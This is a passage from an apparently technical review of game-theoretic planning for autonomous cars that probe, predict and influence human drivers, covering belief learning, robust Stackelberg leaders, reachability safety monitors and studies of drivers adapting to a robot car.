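Eight people aged 21 to 26, all with at least two years of driving experience, tested the planner in a two-dimensional driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each drove both attentively and while playing a game on a phone, and drove with both the probing robot and one that updated its belief passively. Each robot's estimated probability that the driver was attentive was recorded. Across both robots, it averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing robot's estimates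 were significantly more accurate for both groups.

The evidence is weaker than its statistics suggest. The analysis gives an F statistic of 3,080 for the difference between attentive and distracted drivers, and 1,445 for the interaction between attention and type of robot. Values that large from eight people probably come from counting many time steps per person, so they are weak evidence that the result would carry over to other drivers. Attentive driving and playing a phone game are also about as different as two driving states can be. It would be harder to distinguish two attentive drivers who differ in how much they mind a small gap.

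Probing is also riskier than passive learning. The robot nudges in to find out whether the driver is distracted, and a distracted driver is the most likely to hit it. Sadigh and colleagues kept collision avoidance in the robot's reward partly for this reason. In their study, when drivers were distracted, the robot returned to its own lane, braked less hard in front of them, and stopped or backed up at the intersection. The researchers did not test whether people accept being probed, and they note that a defensive driver might respond by becoming more aggressive.

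*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* reports that active probing also makes the robot more efficient. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) likewise found that probing gave better overall results than passive learning in simulated driving. Its probing objective was again a hand-designed addition to the robot's reward.

Researchers disagree about what such an addition should measure. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026), which studies lane changes, describes methods that choose the action expected to rule out the largest volume of hypotheses, and others that maximise information gain. Another method compares the outcomes predicted by each pair of hypotheses and maximises the smallest difference. *Pride and Prejudice* objects that comparing pairs captures only part of the information gain.

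None of these measures accounts for whether the information is useful. A robot with an information bonus would give up some reward to distinguish θ = 1 from θ = 4, even though its next move would be the same in either case. *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (2021) replaces information gain with the expected change in the robot's reward. In one simulated encounter, the robot became fairly sure that a driver's altruism, on a scale from 0 to 1, was below 0.5. With the new bonus, but not with the information bonus, it then tested whether the value was above 5/18, because above that threshold a different outcome would have yielded a higher reward.

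### Probing that arises from planning over future beliefs

A robot can also work out for itself how much information is worth, without a bonus. The idea comes from dual control, a theory that the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum published in 1960. A controller's actions have two effects: they move the system, and they change what the controller will know about it later. The best plan takes both into account. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, applied this idea to cars. Written with rewards, the value of being in state *s* with belief *p* at step *k* is

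$$V_k(s,p)=\max_{u_R}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_R(s,u_R,u_H)+V_{k+1}(s',p')\big].$$

The future value $V_{k+1}$ depends on the next belief *p*′. An action that gives the robot information raises $V_{k+1}$ when that information improves the robot's later decisions. If the information would not change any later decision, $V_{k+1}$ stays the same and the robot has no reason to probe. The formula therefore needs no weight λ for a designer to tune.

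This equation is intractable to solve exactly because the robot would need a plan for every belief it might form. Hu and Fisac approximate the solution with a tree of scenarios. For the first few steps, the tree branches over sampled drivers and reactions, and the robot updates its belief along each branch. After that, each branch continues without further learning. The robot optimises its actions over the whole tree, carries out the first one and replans.

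The dual-control planner was tested against other planners in simulated driving, with 100 trials for each setting of each planner. On a highway, the robot had to overtake a driver without knowing how attentive the driver was or which lane the driver preferred. The dual-control planner's collision rate stayed below 15 per cent, even with the least cautious settings. A planner with a tuned information bonus also had few collisions, but its driving cost was consistently higher. In one trial, the dual-control robot approached along the centre of the road, which revealed the driver's preferred lane and left the robot room to escape. When the driver's preference changed after six seconds, the robot swerved right and avoided a crash, while all the planners that did not probe the driver collided.

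A 15 per cent collision rate would be unacceptable on a road, so the comparison shows only which planner handles uncertainty better. The simulated drivers also came from the same kind of game model that the robot used to predict them. Hu and Fisac's planner also ran slower than real time, taking 0.48 seconds on average to plan each 0.2-second step with one human present, and four seconds with three.

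The merging example shows how little deliberate probing can add. Suppose the robot merges in front of the same driver twice, with β = 50 as before. If it considers only the first merge when choosing its first move, it picks *r* = 0.56. What it learns from the driver's response raises the expected reward of the second merge by 0.07, about half of what perfect knowledge of the driver's reward would add. A robot that plans for both merges together makes a slightly bolder first move of about 0.6, which adds less than 0.01 to the total expected reward.

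A robot that acted only to gain information would start with *r* = 1, where the drivers' responses differ most. It would earn 0.22 from the first merge instead of 0.56, giving up 0.34 for information that is worth at most 0.13. Probing is more useful when the robot's ordinary plan would reveal nothing, for example when a cautious robot would otherwise stay in its own lane.

### One number for how selfish a driver is

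A robot with a few seconds of data can estimate only a few parameters. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimate a single one, social value orientation, which psychologists use to describe how people divide rewards between themselves and others. The modelled driver maximises

$$g=\cos(\varphi)\,r_{\text{self}}+\sin(\varphi)\,r_{\text{other}},$$

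where φ is an angle. At 0° the driver is egoistic and counts only their own reward. At 45° they are prosocial and weigh both rewards equally, and at 90° they are altruistic and count only the other's. At −45° they are competitive and try to get more than the other driver.

Schwarting and colleagues first learned the reward functions from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101. To estimate φ, they predicted how a driver would move for each candidate angle and gave more probability to angles for which the prediction matched the driver's actual path. They modelled the drivers as choosing simultaneously because it is often unclear who leads in traffic.

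The predictions were tested on 92 merges from the recordings. The table gives the mean squared error in predicted position, relative to a model that treats the other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes.

| Prediction model | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Other cars as moving obstacles | 1.00 |
| Game between egoistic drivers | 0.95 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each encounter | 0.82 |
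| Game with a continuously updated angle | 0.75 |

The game alone reduced the error by only 5 per cent. Most of the 25 per cent improvement came from fitting a separate angle to each driver, and then from letting that angle change during the merge. Fitting an extra number to each driver would probably improve prediction whatever the number represented, so the result does not show that the angle measures selfishness.

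One of the recorded merges raises the same doubt. The driver behind started with an egoistic angle, became more prosocial while dropping back to open a gap, and turned egoistic again after the other car merged. A personality trait would not normally change twice in a few seconds, so the angle seems to describe what the driver is doing at the moment.

The merging example shows why θ and φ are hard to separate. If a driver with θ = 1 also gives weight to the robot's reward, the best response is the same as that of an egoistic driver with θ = 1 + 4 tan φ. A driver who gives way by 0.2*r* may therefore be egoistic with θ = 0.25, or may mind small gaps more, with θ = 1, but be slightly competitive, with φ = −10.6°. The robot can't tell which, but it doesn't need to for this merge because both drivers respond the same way.

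The estimate also depends on the cars affecting each other. In a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°, the estimate was vague while the cars were far apart, settled on the right value once they interacted, and drifted away from it after the merge.

### Fitting everyone's rewards at once

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning explains one person's behaviour at a time. When several drivers react to one another, each driver's path depends on what all of them want. An inverse dynamic game looks for a set of reward functions that would make their joint behaviour an equilibrium. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, write the problem as

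$$\max_{\theta,\,\mathbf{x},\,\mathbf{u}}\;p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u})\quad\text{subject to }(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u})\text{ being a Nash equilibrium for }\theta.$$

Here **y** is what the sensors recorded, **x** and **u** are the players' true movements and actions, and θ contains every player's reward parameters. The method estimates the movements and rewards together, so it can use the assumption that the players are in equilibrium to fill in data the sensors did not record.

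An older approach first reconstructs the movements from the recordings and then fits the rewards to them, using the kind of method that Karg and colleagues examined. Peters and colleagues compared this approach with the joint method on 880 simulated 25-second recordings of two vehicles avoiding each other, 40 at each of 22 noise levels. The older approach produced unusable rewards for 104 recordings, and for 218 when the sensors did not record speed. The joint method produced usable rewards every time. It worked only on completed recordings, but *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters and Rubies-Royo, 2023) extended it to learn and predict while the interaction continues.

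The estimates depend on which equilibrium the researcher assumes. Suppose an observer sees a human driver merge fully, *r* = 1, while the driver behind gives way by *b* = 0.5. The merging driver's reward is 2*r* − *k*(*r* − *b*)², and the observer wants to estimate *k*, which measures how much this driver minds a small gap. If the drivers chose at the same time, the merge is optimal when *k* = 2. If the merging driver led and expected the other to give way half as far as they merged, it is optimal when *k* = 4. An observer who assumes the wrong order of play therefore misjudges *k* by a factor of two.

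In *LUCIDGames*, Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2020) estimate rewards fast enough to use them while driving. They point out that Schwarting and colleagues' method needs to know each driver's preferred speed or lane in advance. Their robot estimates both, along with an aggressiveness parameter, meaning how heavily a driver penalises being close to other cars. The robot keeps a set of guesses about these parameters and solves the game for each one. After the cars move, it shifts its belief towards the guesses that best predicted their positions.

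In simulations with three cars, the robot updated its estimates and its plan about 38 times a second. At first, its predictions of the other cars' paths over three seconds were off by about 4 metres. Within about a second, its error was close to that of a robot that knew the true rewards. The robot was also more careful when it was uncertain, because it could keep clear of all the paths that were possible under its estimates.

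It learned some parameters much better than others. After 12 seconds, the median error had shrunk by a factor of 100 for preferred speed, 20 for preferred lane, and only 2 for aggressiveness. Aggressiveness is the parameter most like θ, so it is the one a robot most needs when deciding whether to cut in.

Le Cleac'h and colleagues note that a robot cannot estimate aggressiveness while the cars are far apart, because no driver then incurs the penalty for closeness. They argue that this does not matter in practice, since the parameter affects behaviour only once the cars are close. That is a good answer for a robot that only predicts, but a leader has to choose whether to come close before it can estimate the parameter.

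The method also assumes that the other drivers know everyone's reward function, including the robot's. Without this assumption, the robot would have to estimate the drivers' estimates of its own reward. In the experiments, the simulated drivers had only noisy estimates of the reward functions, and the method still worked.

### A leader that faces unknown followers for many rounds

A fleet of cars can pool what it learns from thousands of drivers. Theorists study how much a leader in this position loses by not knowing the followers at the start. Earlier results showed that a leader facing one fixed follower can find its best strategy after observing a number of responses that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. In *Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents*, Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020) allow the type of follower to change every round, even in the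 worst possible order for the leader.

They measure the loss by regret. If $x_t$ is the leader's action in round *t*, $\theta_t$ is the follower's type and $y(x,\theta)$ is that type's response to *x*, the regret after *T* rounds is

$$\max_{x}\sum_{t=1}^{T}U_L\big(x,y(x,\theta_t)\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}U_L\big(x_t,y(x_t,\theta_t)\big).$$

Regret is how much more the leader would have earned by always playing the best single action, chosen with hindsight. Sessa and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds *T*, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

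The algorithm uses past rounds to calculate a range of plausible responses to each action, then scores the action optimistically, as if the follower will give the most favourable response in that range. An action can therefore score highly either because it is good or because the leader knows little about it. If the score was too optimistic, the follower's response narrows the range and the score falls.

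The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The leader knows its own reward function, and that function has no sudden jumps.
- Similar actions and similar types of follower bring similar responses, in a sense of "similar" that the leader knows in advance.
- After each round, the leader sees the response, perhaps with some noise, and finds out which type of follower it faced.

The second assumption suits the merging example, where *b* rises in proportion to *r*. It fails in the game of Up, Down, Left and Right, where the follower's response changes abruptly at the point where the leader's payoff is highest. The third assumption is hard to meet on a road, because drivers don't report θ after a merge.

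Regret is also a modest standard, because it compares the leader only with the best single action. If half of all drivers have θ = 1 and half have θ = 0.25, that action is *r* = 0.56, and a leader with no regret is guaranteed an average payoff of only about 0.56. A leader could average 0.70 by treating each driver differently, but it would have to know the driver's type before acting. The theory also allows the leader to do badly in early rounds as long as it improves, and with cars, a bad round can be a crash. Sessa and colleagues say that such algorithms need additional measures to keep the system safe at all times.

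Their experiments involved slower decisions. In a simulated wildlife park, rangers chose patrols without knowing how poachers would respond, and found the best available strategy after about 60 rounds. That strategy did better than a plan based on 1,000 random observations collected beforehand, which suggests that it helps to gather data near the actions that matter.

A leader can learn the follower's reward faster by choosing actions that reveal more about it, as recent work on active inverse learning in Stackelberg games proposes. Like Wu and colleagues' proof about learning from a follower's mistakes, this approach relies on the follower responding to each action according to its true reward.

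### When the driver knows that the robot is learning

People behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. Dragan gives the example of a gymnastics coach, who simplifies and exaggerates a movement instead of performing it as at the Olympics. An expert in the formal model chooses the actions with the highest reward, whereas a teacher chooses the actions that make the robot's belief in the true θ as high as possible:

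$$\mathbf{u}_H^{\text{teacher}}=\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H}\;p'(\theta_{\text{true}}\mid\mathbf{u}_H).$$

In one of Dragan's examples, a person moves through a space with two equally valuable places. An expert goes straight to the nearer one, so the robot may never infer that the other is valuable too. A teacher visits both to show the robot that both are valuable. If the robot interprets a teacher's behaviour as an expert's, it could conclude that the person likes detours.

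A driver who does not want the robot in the lane has a reason to mislead it about θ. Suppose a driver with θ = 1 acts as if θ = 0.25. Once the robot is convinced, it moves in by 0.39 instead of 1. The driver's true reward rises from −0.5 to −0.10, and the robot's reward falls from 1 to 0.39.

Pretending lowers the driver's reward while the robot is still learning, but can raise it later. If the robot probes with *r* = 0.56, giving way by 0.11 instead of the honest 0.28 lowers the driver's reward by 0.06, then raises it by 0.40 on the merge that follows. The driver has reason to pretend only if they know that the robot learns and expect it to act on what it has learned, either later in the same encounter or in another one.

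The driver can do even better by acting as if θ = 0 and never giving way. The robot then takes a quarter of the lane and the driver gets −0.06, the same as the driver would get by leading. Because the robot adjusts to the behaviour the driver shows it, the driver commits first. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that a follower can always efficiently compute false payoffs that make the leader choose a commitment that is optimal, or nearly so, for the follower.

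The guarantee of low regret does not protect the leader here. The algorithm cannot distinguish a driver who always acts as if θ = 0.25 from one whose θ really is 0.25. The best response to that driver is *r* = 0.39, so a leader that plays it has no regret, even though it could have earned 1 from the same person.

Learning shifts the burden of merging onto the drivers most willing to make room, so even honest drivers can have reason to dislike a robot that learns. A driver with θ = 1 gets −0.16 against a robot that always chooses *r* = 0.56, but −0.5 against one that learns how accommodating the driver is. A driver with θ = 0.25 does better when the robot learns, going from −0.06 to −0.03.

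If every driver with θ = 1 imitated drivers with θ = 0.25, the robot would see only drivers who give way by 0.2*r*, and it would earn 0.39 from each of them. A robot that never adjusted to individual drivers would give them no reason to pretend, and would earn 0.56 on average.

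## Planning for the worst plausible human response

When θ is equally likely to be 1 or 0.25, the move with the best average result, *r* = 0.56, earns only 0.32 if the driver has θ = 0.25. A more cautious robot considers every kind of driver it can't rule out and chooses the move whose worst result is best.

### The robust leader's problem

Write Θ for the set of reward parameters that the robot can't rule out. A robust leader solves

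$$\max_{\mathbf{u}_R}\;\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\;R_R\big(s^0,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H^{*}(\mathbf{u}_R;\theta)\big),$$

while a leader that averages over a belief *p* solves

$$\max_{\mathbf{u}_R}\;\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}p(\theta)\,R_R\big(s^0,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H^{*}(\mathbf{u}_R;\theta)\big).$$

The robust leader needs only the set of possible θ values, not their probabilities. This helps when the robot has little data, but it also means that evidence can change the robot's plan only by ruling out a value. If 999 drivers in 1,000 had θ = 1 and the other one had θ = 0.25, the averaging leader would move almost fully into the lane, while the robust leader would act as if every driver had θ = 0.25.

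Suppose θ could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. The robot's reward for a move *r* is 2*r* − 4*r*²/(1 + θ)², which is lowest at θ = 0.25 because that driver makes the least room. A robust leader therefore plans for θ = 0.25 and moves in by 0.39, which guarantees a reward of at least 0.39. If θ turns out to be 1, the robot gets 0.63, which is 0.37 less than it could have got by knowing θ.

A third rule minimizes the largest regret, where regret is how much more reward the robot would have received if it had known θ. Sinha notes that researchers have used regret in security games, where a defender commits to a strategy and an attacker responds. The table compares the rules.

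| How the robot chooses | Move *r* | Reward if θ = 0.25 | Reward if θ = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Best average | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Smallest largest regret | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Assumes θ = 1 | 1 | −0.56 | 1 | 0.22 |

The robust move lowers the average reward by 0.05 but raises the worst result from 0.32 to 0.39. That is a poor trade if the reward measures lost time, and a better one if low rewards stand for crashes. The robust move is also better for the driver. A driver with θ = 1 gets −0.08 from it, compared with −0.5 when the robot takes the whole lane.

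Which human responses the robot counts as plausible matters more than whether it plans for the worst case or the average. If θ could be as low as 0, the robust leader picks *r* = 0.25, the same move as a robot that predicts no reaction. If the driver might also speed up to close the gap (*b* = −0.25), the robot's best move is to stay out of the lane.

### Careless followers and several followers

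A driver can respond a little carelessly even when the robot knows θ exactly. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies a leader that guards against every response that gives the follower a reward within δ of the best. The leader doesn't need to know whether the follower misread the situation, miscalculated or has slightly different preferences.

In the game of Up, Down, Left and Right, the leader can use this rule to decide how far to stay from the tie. With δ = 0.1, the leader can play Up 45 per cent of the time, because the follower would then get 0.1 less from Left than from Right. This guarantees the leader 2.45, just under the 2.5 it could approach if the follower were perfectly careful. Bulinski and colleagues recommend considering such methods whenever the leader's best commitment is a lottery.

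Gan and colleagues prove that in finite games, under a mild condition, the leader's loss is at most proportional to δ when δ is small. The loss is larger in the merging example, where actions are continuous. A driver with θ = 1 loses only 0.02 by giving way 0.1 less than the best response. A robot that guards against such drivers moves in by 0.8 and guarantees itself 0.6 instead of 1. In general, the robot can guarantee itself 1 − 2√(2δ), which falls steeply when δ is close to zero.

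A commitment with this guarantee is also hard to compute. An optimistic leader can find its best commitment efficiently, but Gan and colleagues prove that even closely approximating the robust one is NP-hard, so an efficient method for large games is unlikely to exist.

A leader may face several possible responses even when nobody is careless. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming strictly convex costs, which give a single follower only one best response, as in the merging example. But when several followers respond to one another, there can be more than one equilibrium.

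*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* gives an example in which two followers earn points only if they make the same choice, and the leader loses whatever the followers gain.

| Leader's action | Followers both choose 0 | Followers both choose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | each gains 2, leader gets −4 | each gains 3, leader gets −6 |
| 1 | each gains 1, leader gets −2 | each gains 100, leader gets −200 |

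An optimistic leader plays 1 and hopes for a payoff of −2, but the followers have good reason to pick the equilibrium that gives it −200. A robust leader plays 0 and gets at least −6. In another of the paper's examples, a leader that guards only against exact equilibria expects 4, but followers who are arbitrarily close to equilibrium can reduce its payoff to 1.

### A game against an imagined opponent

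Many safety methods for robots apply worst-case reasoning only to collisions and let an ordinary planner pursue the rest of the reward. They treat the encounter as a game in which the human tries to cause a crash. Let *g*(*x*) be the safety margin in state *x*, for instance the distance between two cars minus the smallest acceptable distance. Then

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\;\max_{u_R}\;\min_{u_H\in\mathcal{U}}V(x')\Big\},$$

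where *x*′ is the next state and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of human actions that the robot guards against. *V*(*x*) is the smallest margin the robot will have to accept from *x* onwards if it plays as well as possible and the human does the worst thing in $\mathcal{U}$ at every step. If *V*(*x*) is at least zero, the robot can always avoid a collision. Engineers call this calculation Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. A safety monitor built on it leaves the planner in control until *V* gets close to zero, then takes over.

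If $\mathcal{U}$ contains everything the other car can physically do, the monitor will stop the robot from merging in front of a driver who was about to make room. The methods below shrink $\mathcal{U}$ in different ways, and each is safe only if the person's real action stays inside the smaller set.

### Trusting the game while it predicts well

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, use a Stackelberg model of the driver to narrow the set, and widen it again when the model predicts badly. The robot keeps a joint belief about whether the driver is leading or following and about the rationality parameter β, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20. It then repeats these steps:

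1. It compares the driver's recent movements with what each combination of role and β predicts, and updates the belief.
2. It predicts the driver's possible movements over the next two seconds and discards any with a probability below 0.001.
3. It takes the strongest and weakest acceleration and steering in the remaining movements as the limits of $\mathcal{U}$.
4. It looks up the unsafe states for those limits, which the researchers computed in advance.

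The robot raises its estimate of β when the driver acts as the game predicts, which leaves fewer plausible movements to guard against. Other behavior lowers the estimate and widens the set, until the robot is again guarding against all movements.

Tian and colleagues simulated a merge into a roundabout 20 times with each of three kinds of driver. The robot never collided, whether it used the adjustable set or guarded against every possible human response. The table shows how often the safety monitor overrode the planner.

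| Simulated driver | Override rate, all actions | Override rate, adjustable set | Gain in robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28% |
| Plays it with mistakes | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18% |
| Ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |

The method needs both β and the game. When the researchers removed β, so that the robot relied completely on the game, it collided with the driver who ignored it in 25 per cent of runs. When they kept β but removed the game, the robot never collided with a driver who played the game, but the monitor intervened about as often as when it guarded against everything.

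Twenty runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety, since they are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 14 per cent. The robot also relies on the driver's past behaviour. If a driver who has been yielding normally looks down at a phone, the robot will at first still plan for a narrow set of responses.

The researchers also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The adjustable monitor flagged fewer of them as unsafe than the monitor that guarded against everything. But even a monitor given the range of actions the driver was about to use was more cautious than the people in the recordings.

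### Planning for what the robot will learn

The monitor of Tian and colleagues fixes $\mathcal{U}$ each time it looks ahead, as if the robot would learn nothing more about the driver. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, include the robot's belief *p* in the state of the game:

$$V(x,p)=\min\Big\{g(x),\;\max_{u_R}\;\min_{u_H\in\mathcal{U}(x,p)}V(x',p')\Big\}.$$

The full version also requires the robot to reach a goal. The set $\mathcal{U}(x,p)$ contains every action available to any type of person whose probability is above a threshold, such as 0.2. Each human action affects the next belief *p*′ and therefore the next set. The imagined opponent can exploit this by hiding its type until it is too late for the robot to use the information. The robot can counter by choosing actions that force the opponent to reveal its type.

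In the main example, a car approaches someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. A pedestrian can move at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, and a rider at up to 8 metres per second in one direction only. In one simulated run, the person switched between the two kinds of movement to keep the car uncertain. The car turned left, which drew the person into moving in the direction only a pedestrian can. The car then turned right and passed in front of the person.

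Hu and colleagues prove that the robot can always avoid a collision and reach its goal if it starts in a state where the calculation guarantees this and the person stays within $\mathcal{U}(x,p)$. The second condition, which they call the inference hypothesis, means that the robot must already consider a type of person plausible before the person does anything only that type would do. They tested this in 1,000 runs of a version small enough to solve almost exactly. In some runs, they let the person act like types with a probability as low as 0.05, which violated the hypothesis.

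| What the robot guards against | Failures, hypothesis holds | Average time | Failures, hypothesis broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely type | 11% | 4.5 s | 16.4% |
| Types above the threshold, with later learning | 0% | 4.7 s | 3.3% |
| All types at all times | 0% | 6.3 s | 0% |

Planning for later learning made the robot almost as fast as the careless one, without failures, until the person stepped outside the set.

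The full version has 18 dimensions, too many to solve exactly, so Hu and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the solution. The proof does not cover the approximation. The robot failed in 5.7 per cent of runs against an adversary who obeyed the hypothesis and in 36.4 per cent against one who did not. A robot that guarded against all types failed in 8.1 per cent of runs against the second adversary, but it rarely finished within the ten-second limit. Most people crossing a road are less like the adversary than like a person who walks towards a goal with some noise, and against such a person the learning-aware robot failed in only 0.5 per cent of runs.

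### Influencing people within safe limits

In the *Deception Game*, the set of human responses the robot guards against depends on what the robot believes about the person. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) makes the set depend on the robot's own plan as well. Its method, SLIDE, uses a neural network to predict how the person will move given what the robot is about to do, and the robot guards against every movement that is reasonably likely under that prediction. A plan that moves the person out of the way therefore also shrinks the set, so the robot can use its influence wherever it has a safe way out if the prediction is wrong.

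They tested SLIDE with two simulated arms reaching for two mugs and two bottles. The simulated person preferred to reach for a different kind of object than the robot, and switched targets after noticing that the robot was reaching for the same kind. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

| Robot's planner | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
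| Guards against all actions | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Prediction that ignores the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE reached for a bottle so that the person would go for a mug, which cut the time by about a quarter. The differences in collisions between the last three rows are small enough to be due to chance.

SLIDE's prediction narrowed the set of possible human actions least when the robot was influencing the person. Out of a full range of 20, SLIDE's set was about 8 wide on average, compared with 12 or 13 for the prediction that ignored the robot's plan. Around the moments when the person changed targets, SLIDE's set was about 13 wide and the other about 14. SLIDE's advantage may therefore come mainly from predicting which plan will make the person switch.

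A person who never changed targets did not raise the collision rate, because the set still covered most of what such a person would do. In one run, the robot tried to make the person switch, then gave up and took another object. A person who went for whatever the robot seemed to want doubled the collision rate to 3.8 per cent, because this behaviour was the opposite of the training data and the set often left it out. Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to the planner that guards against everything when predictions prove poor.

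### Responses outside the set

In the merging example, a robot that moves in by 0.39 is guaranteed to earn 0.39 from any driver with θ between 0.25 and 1. That guarantee fails if the driver instead speeds up, and with *b* = −0.2 the robot earns −0.61.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) measured how much of the danger comes from responses outside the set. In 20,000 simulated runs of the road-crossing example against an adversarial person, the robot failed 438 times. Of these failures, 338 occurred in the 475 runs where the person acted outside the set, and 100 occurred in the other 19,525 runs.

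Hu then trained a classifier to recognise starting states from which the person was likely to leave the set. In those states, the robot hands over to a more cautious backup or a human driver instead of using the method. The classifier excluded about 5 per cent of starting states and cut failures to 107 in 20,000 new runs. Hu could then use a statistical method called conformal prediction to certify a safety rate of 99.2 per cent from those runs, up from 97.3 per cent. Conformal prediction uses the failure rate in a sample to put an upper bound on the future failure rate, without assuming that the human model is correct.

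That certificate holds only if future encounters resemble the sampled ones. Hu's samples all used one simulated adversary, and Hu warns that this condition may fail when the robot's actions substantially change how people behave, which is what a robot that influences people is meant to do. A cautious robot can also change how people behave. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, point out that when a robot starts to allow for uncertainty, people respond to its new behaviour, so the data behind its safety margins go out of date.

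They propose adjusting the robot and its uncertainty estimates in turn until both settle, and give conditions under which this happens. In simulations with two and three agents, their method raised success rates by up to 9.6 per cent over other methods based on conformal prediction. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) also updates the robot's policy in rounds, with a safety margin that allows for how people will react to each update.

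## What happens when people meet the same robot repeatedly

A commuter who meets the same kind of automated car every morning learns things about it that someone meeting it for the first time doesn't know. The nested optimisation doesn't account for this learning, because its static human model predicts the same reaction to the hundredth merge as to the first. If the robot learns θ while driving, it refines its estimate of the driver but still assumes that the driver's way of reacting is fixed.

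A person's reaction to the same manoeuvre can change in three ways:

- The person learns what the robot will do. A driver who expects the car to cut in can change lanes before it starts.
- The person learns what the robot will not do. A driver who has seen the car pull back from every near miss can stop making room for it.
- The person comes to want something else. After months of robot cars cutting in, a driver may start to care about keeping them out.

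Swapping the robot for an unfamiliar one could show whether drivers have learned about the robot or changed what they want. Drivers who have only learned about the old robot should start yielding again, whereas drivers who now want something different should treat both robots alike. Sagheb and colleagues note that online recommendation systems can change what users want, often to their detriment, and expect robots to do the same as they become common.

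### Thirty-six encounters with the same car

Sagheb and colleagues tested the static-human premise in a driving simulation. Each participant met the same autonomous car 36 times: 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. The car treated every encounter as a new Stackelberg game in which it moved first, and its task was to slow the human driver down. Its reward at each time step was

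$$r_R=-\dot{s}_H-10\cdot\mathbb{1}\{\text{collision}\},$$

and it assumed that the human's reward was

$$r_H=\dot{s}_H-10\cdot\mathbb{1}\{\text{off road}\}-100\cdot\mathbb{1}\{\text{collision}\}.$$

Here $\dot{s}_H$ is the speed of the human's car along the road, and $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. (The published formula has "on road" in the human's reward, which must be a misprint, because participants earned points for staying on the road.) The penalty for a collision was ten times as large for the human as for the car, so the rewards gave the human more reason to back down.

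Forty-five online participants watched an animation of the start of each encounter, then chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Another ten drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured how far each got before the encounter ended. The table compares the first encounter with the last. A negative statistic means people passed less often, or got less far, in the first encounter.

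| Setting | Passing, online | Distance travelled, in person |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Z = −4.583, p < .001 | t(9) = −2.4, p < .05 |
| Intersection | Z = −3.838, p < .001 | t(9) = −3.1, p < .05 |
| Roundabout | Z = −1.155, p = .248 | t(9) = −5.6, p < .001 |
| All three | Z = −5.798, p < .001 | t(29) = −5.952, p < .001 |

By the end, online participants passed the car more often and in-person drivers got further. The exception was the online roundabout, where people rarely yielded at any stage, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. In person, the increase was clearest at the roundabout. The in-person measure probably reflects some skill at getting past the car as well as a growing refusal to yield, because someone who already passes the car can still learn to pass it faster.

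### What caused the change

A wrong reward function is an unlikely cause. Participants could see their score throughout, and the car used the same score to predict their behavior. A fixed error in the reward would also have made the predictions wrong from the first encounter onward, and would not explain why people changed. However, participants may have cared about more than the score, and any irritation with the car that built up over the 36 encounters would have changed what they wanted. The study did not record why participants acted as they did.

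Participants also weren't just getting used to the controls, since they had practised without the autonomous car until they reached expert-level scores. But they couldn't practise getting past another car on an empty road. The study had no comparison group that met a car not programmed to slow them down, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was general skill at overtaking.

Ten drivers is also a small sample. The combined in-person test has 29 degrees of freedom because it treats ten people in three settings as 30 separate pairs of scores. The tests for single settings use only one pair per person, and all of them show an increase. The increase is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

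The car's goal matters more for how far the result applies to ordinary traffic. The speed terms in the two reward functions cancel when added, so apart from collisions and leaving the road, the car gained exactly what the human lost. People therefore had a strong reason to find a way round it. A merging car, however, needs only a gap, and a driver who provides one may lose very little, so the car's influence might fade more slowly or not at all.

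Sagheb and colleagues conclude that online participants learned to ignore the car, while in-person drivers learned to anticipate and avoid it. Anticipation is an odd reason for this model to fail, because the nested optimisation already assumes a follower who knows the robot's whole plan. A person who learns to predict the car should therefore behave more like the modelled follower. If yielding had been the best response, people who understood the car better would have kept yielding. Perhaps they yielded at first out of caution because the car was unfamiliar, or perhaps the car didn't carry out its plan when they pressed on.

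### Why yielding fades

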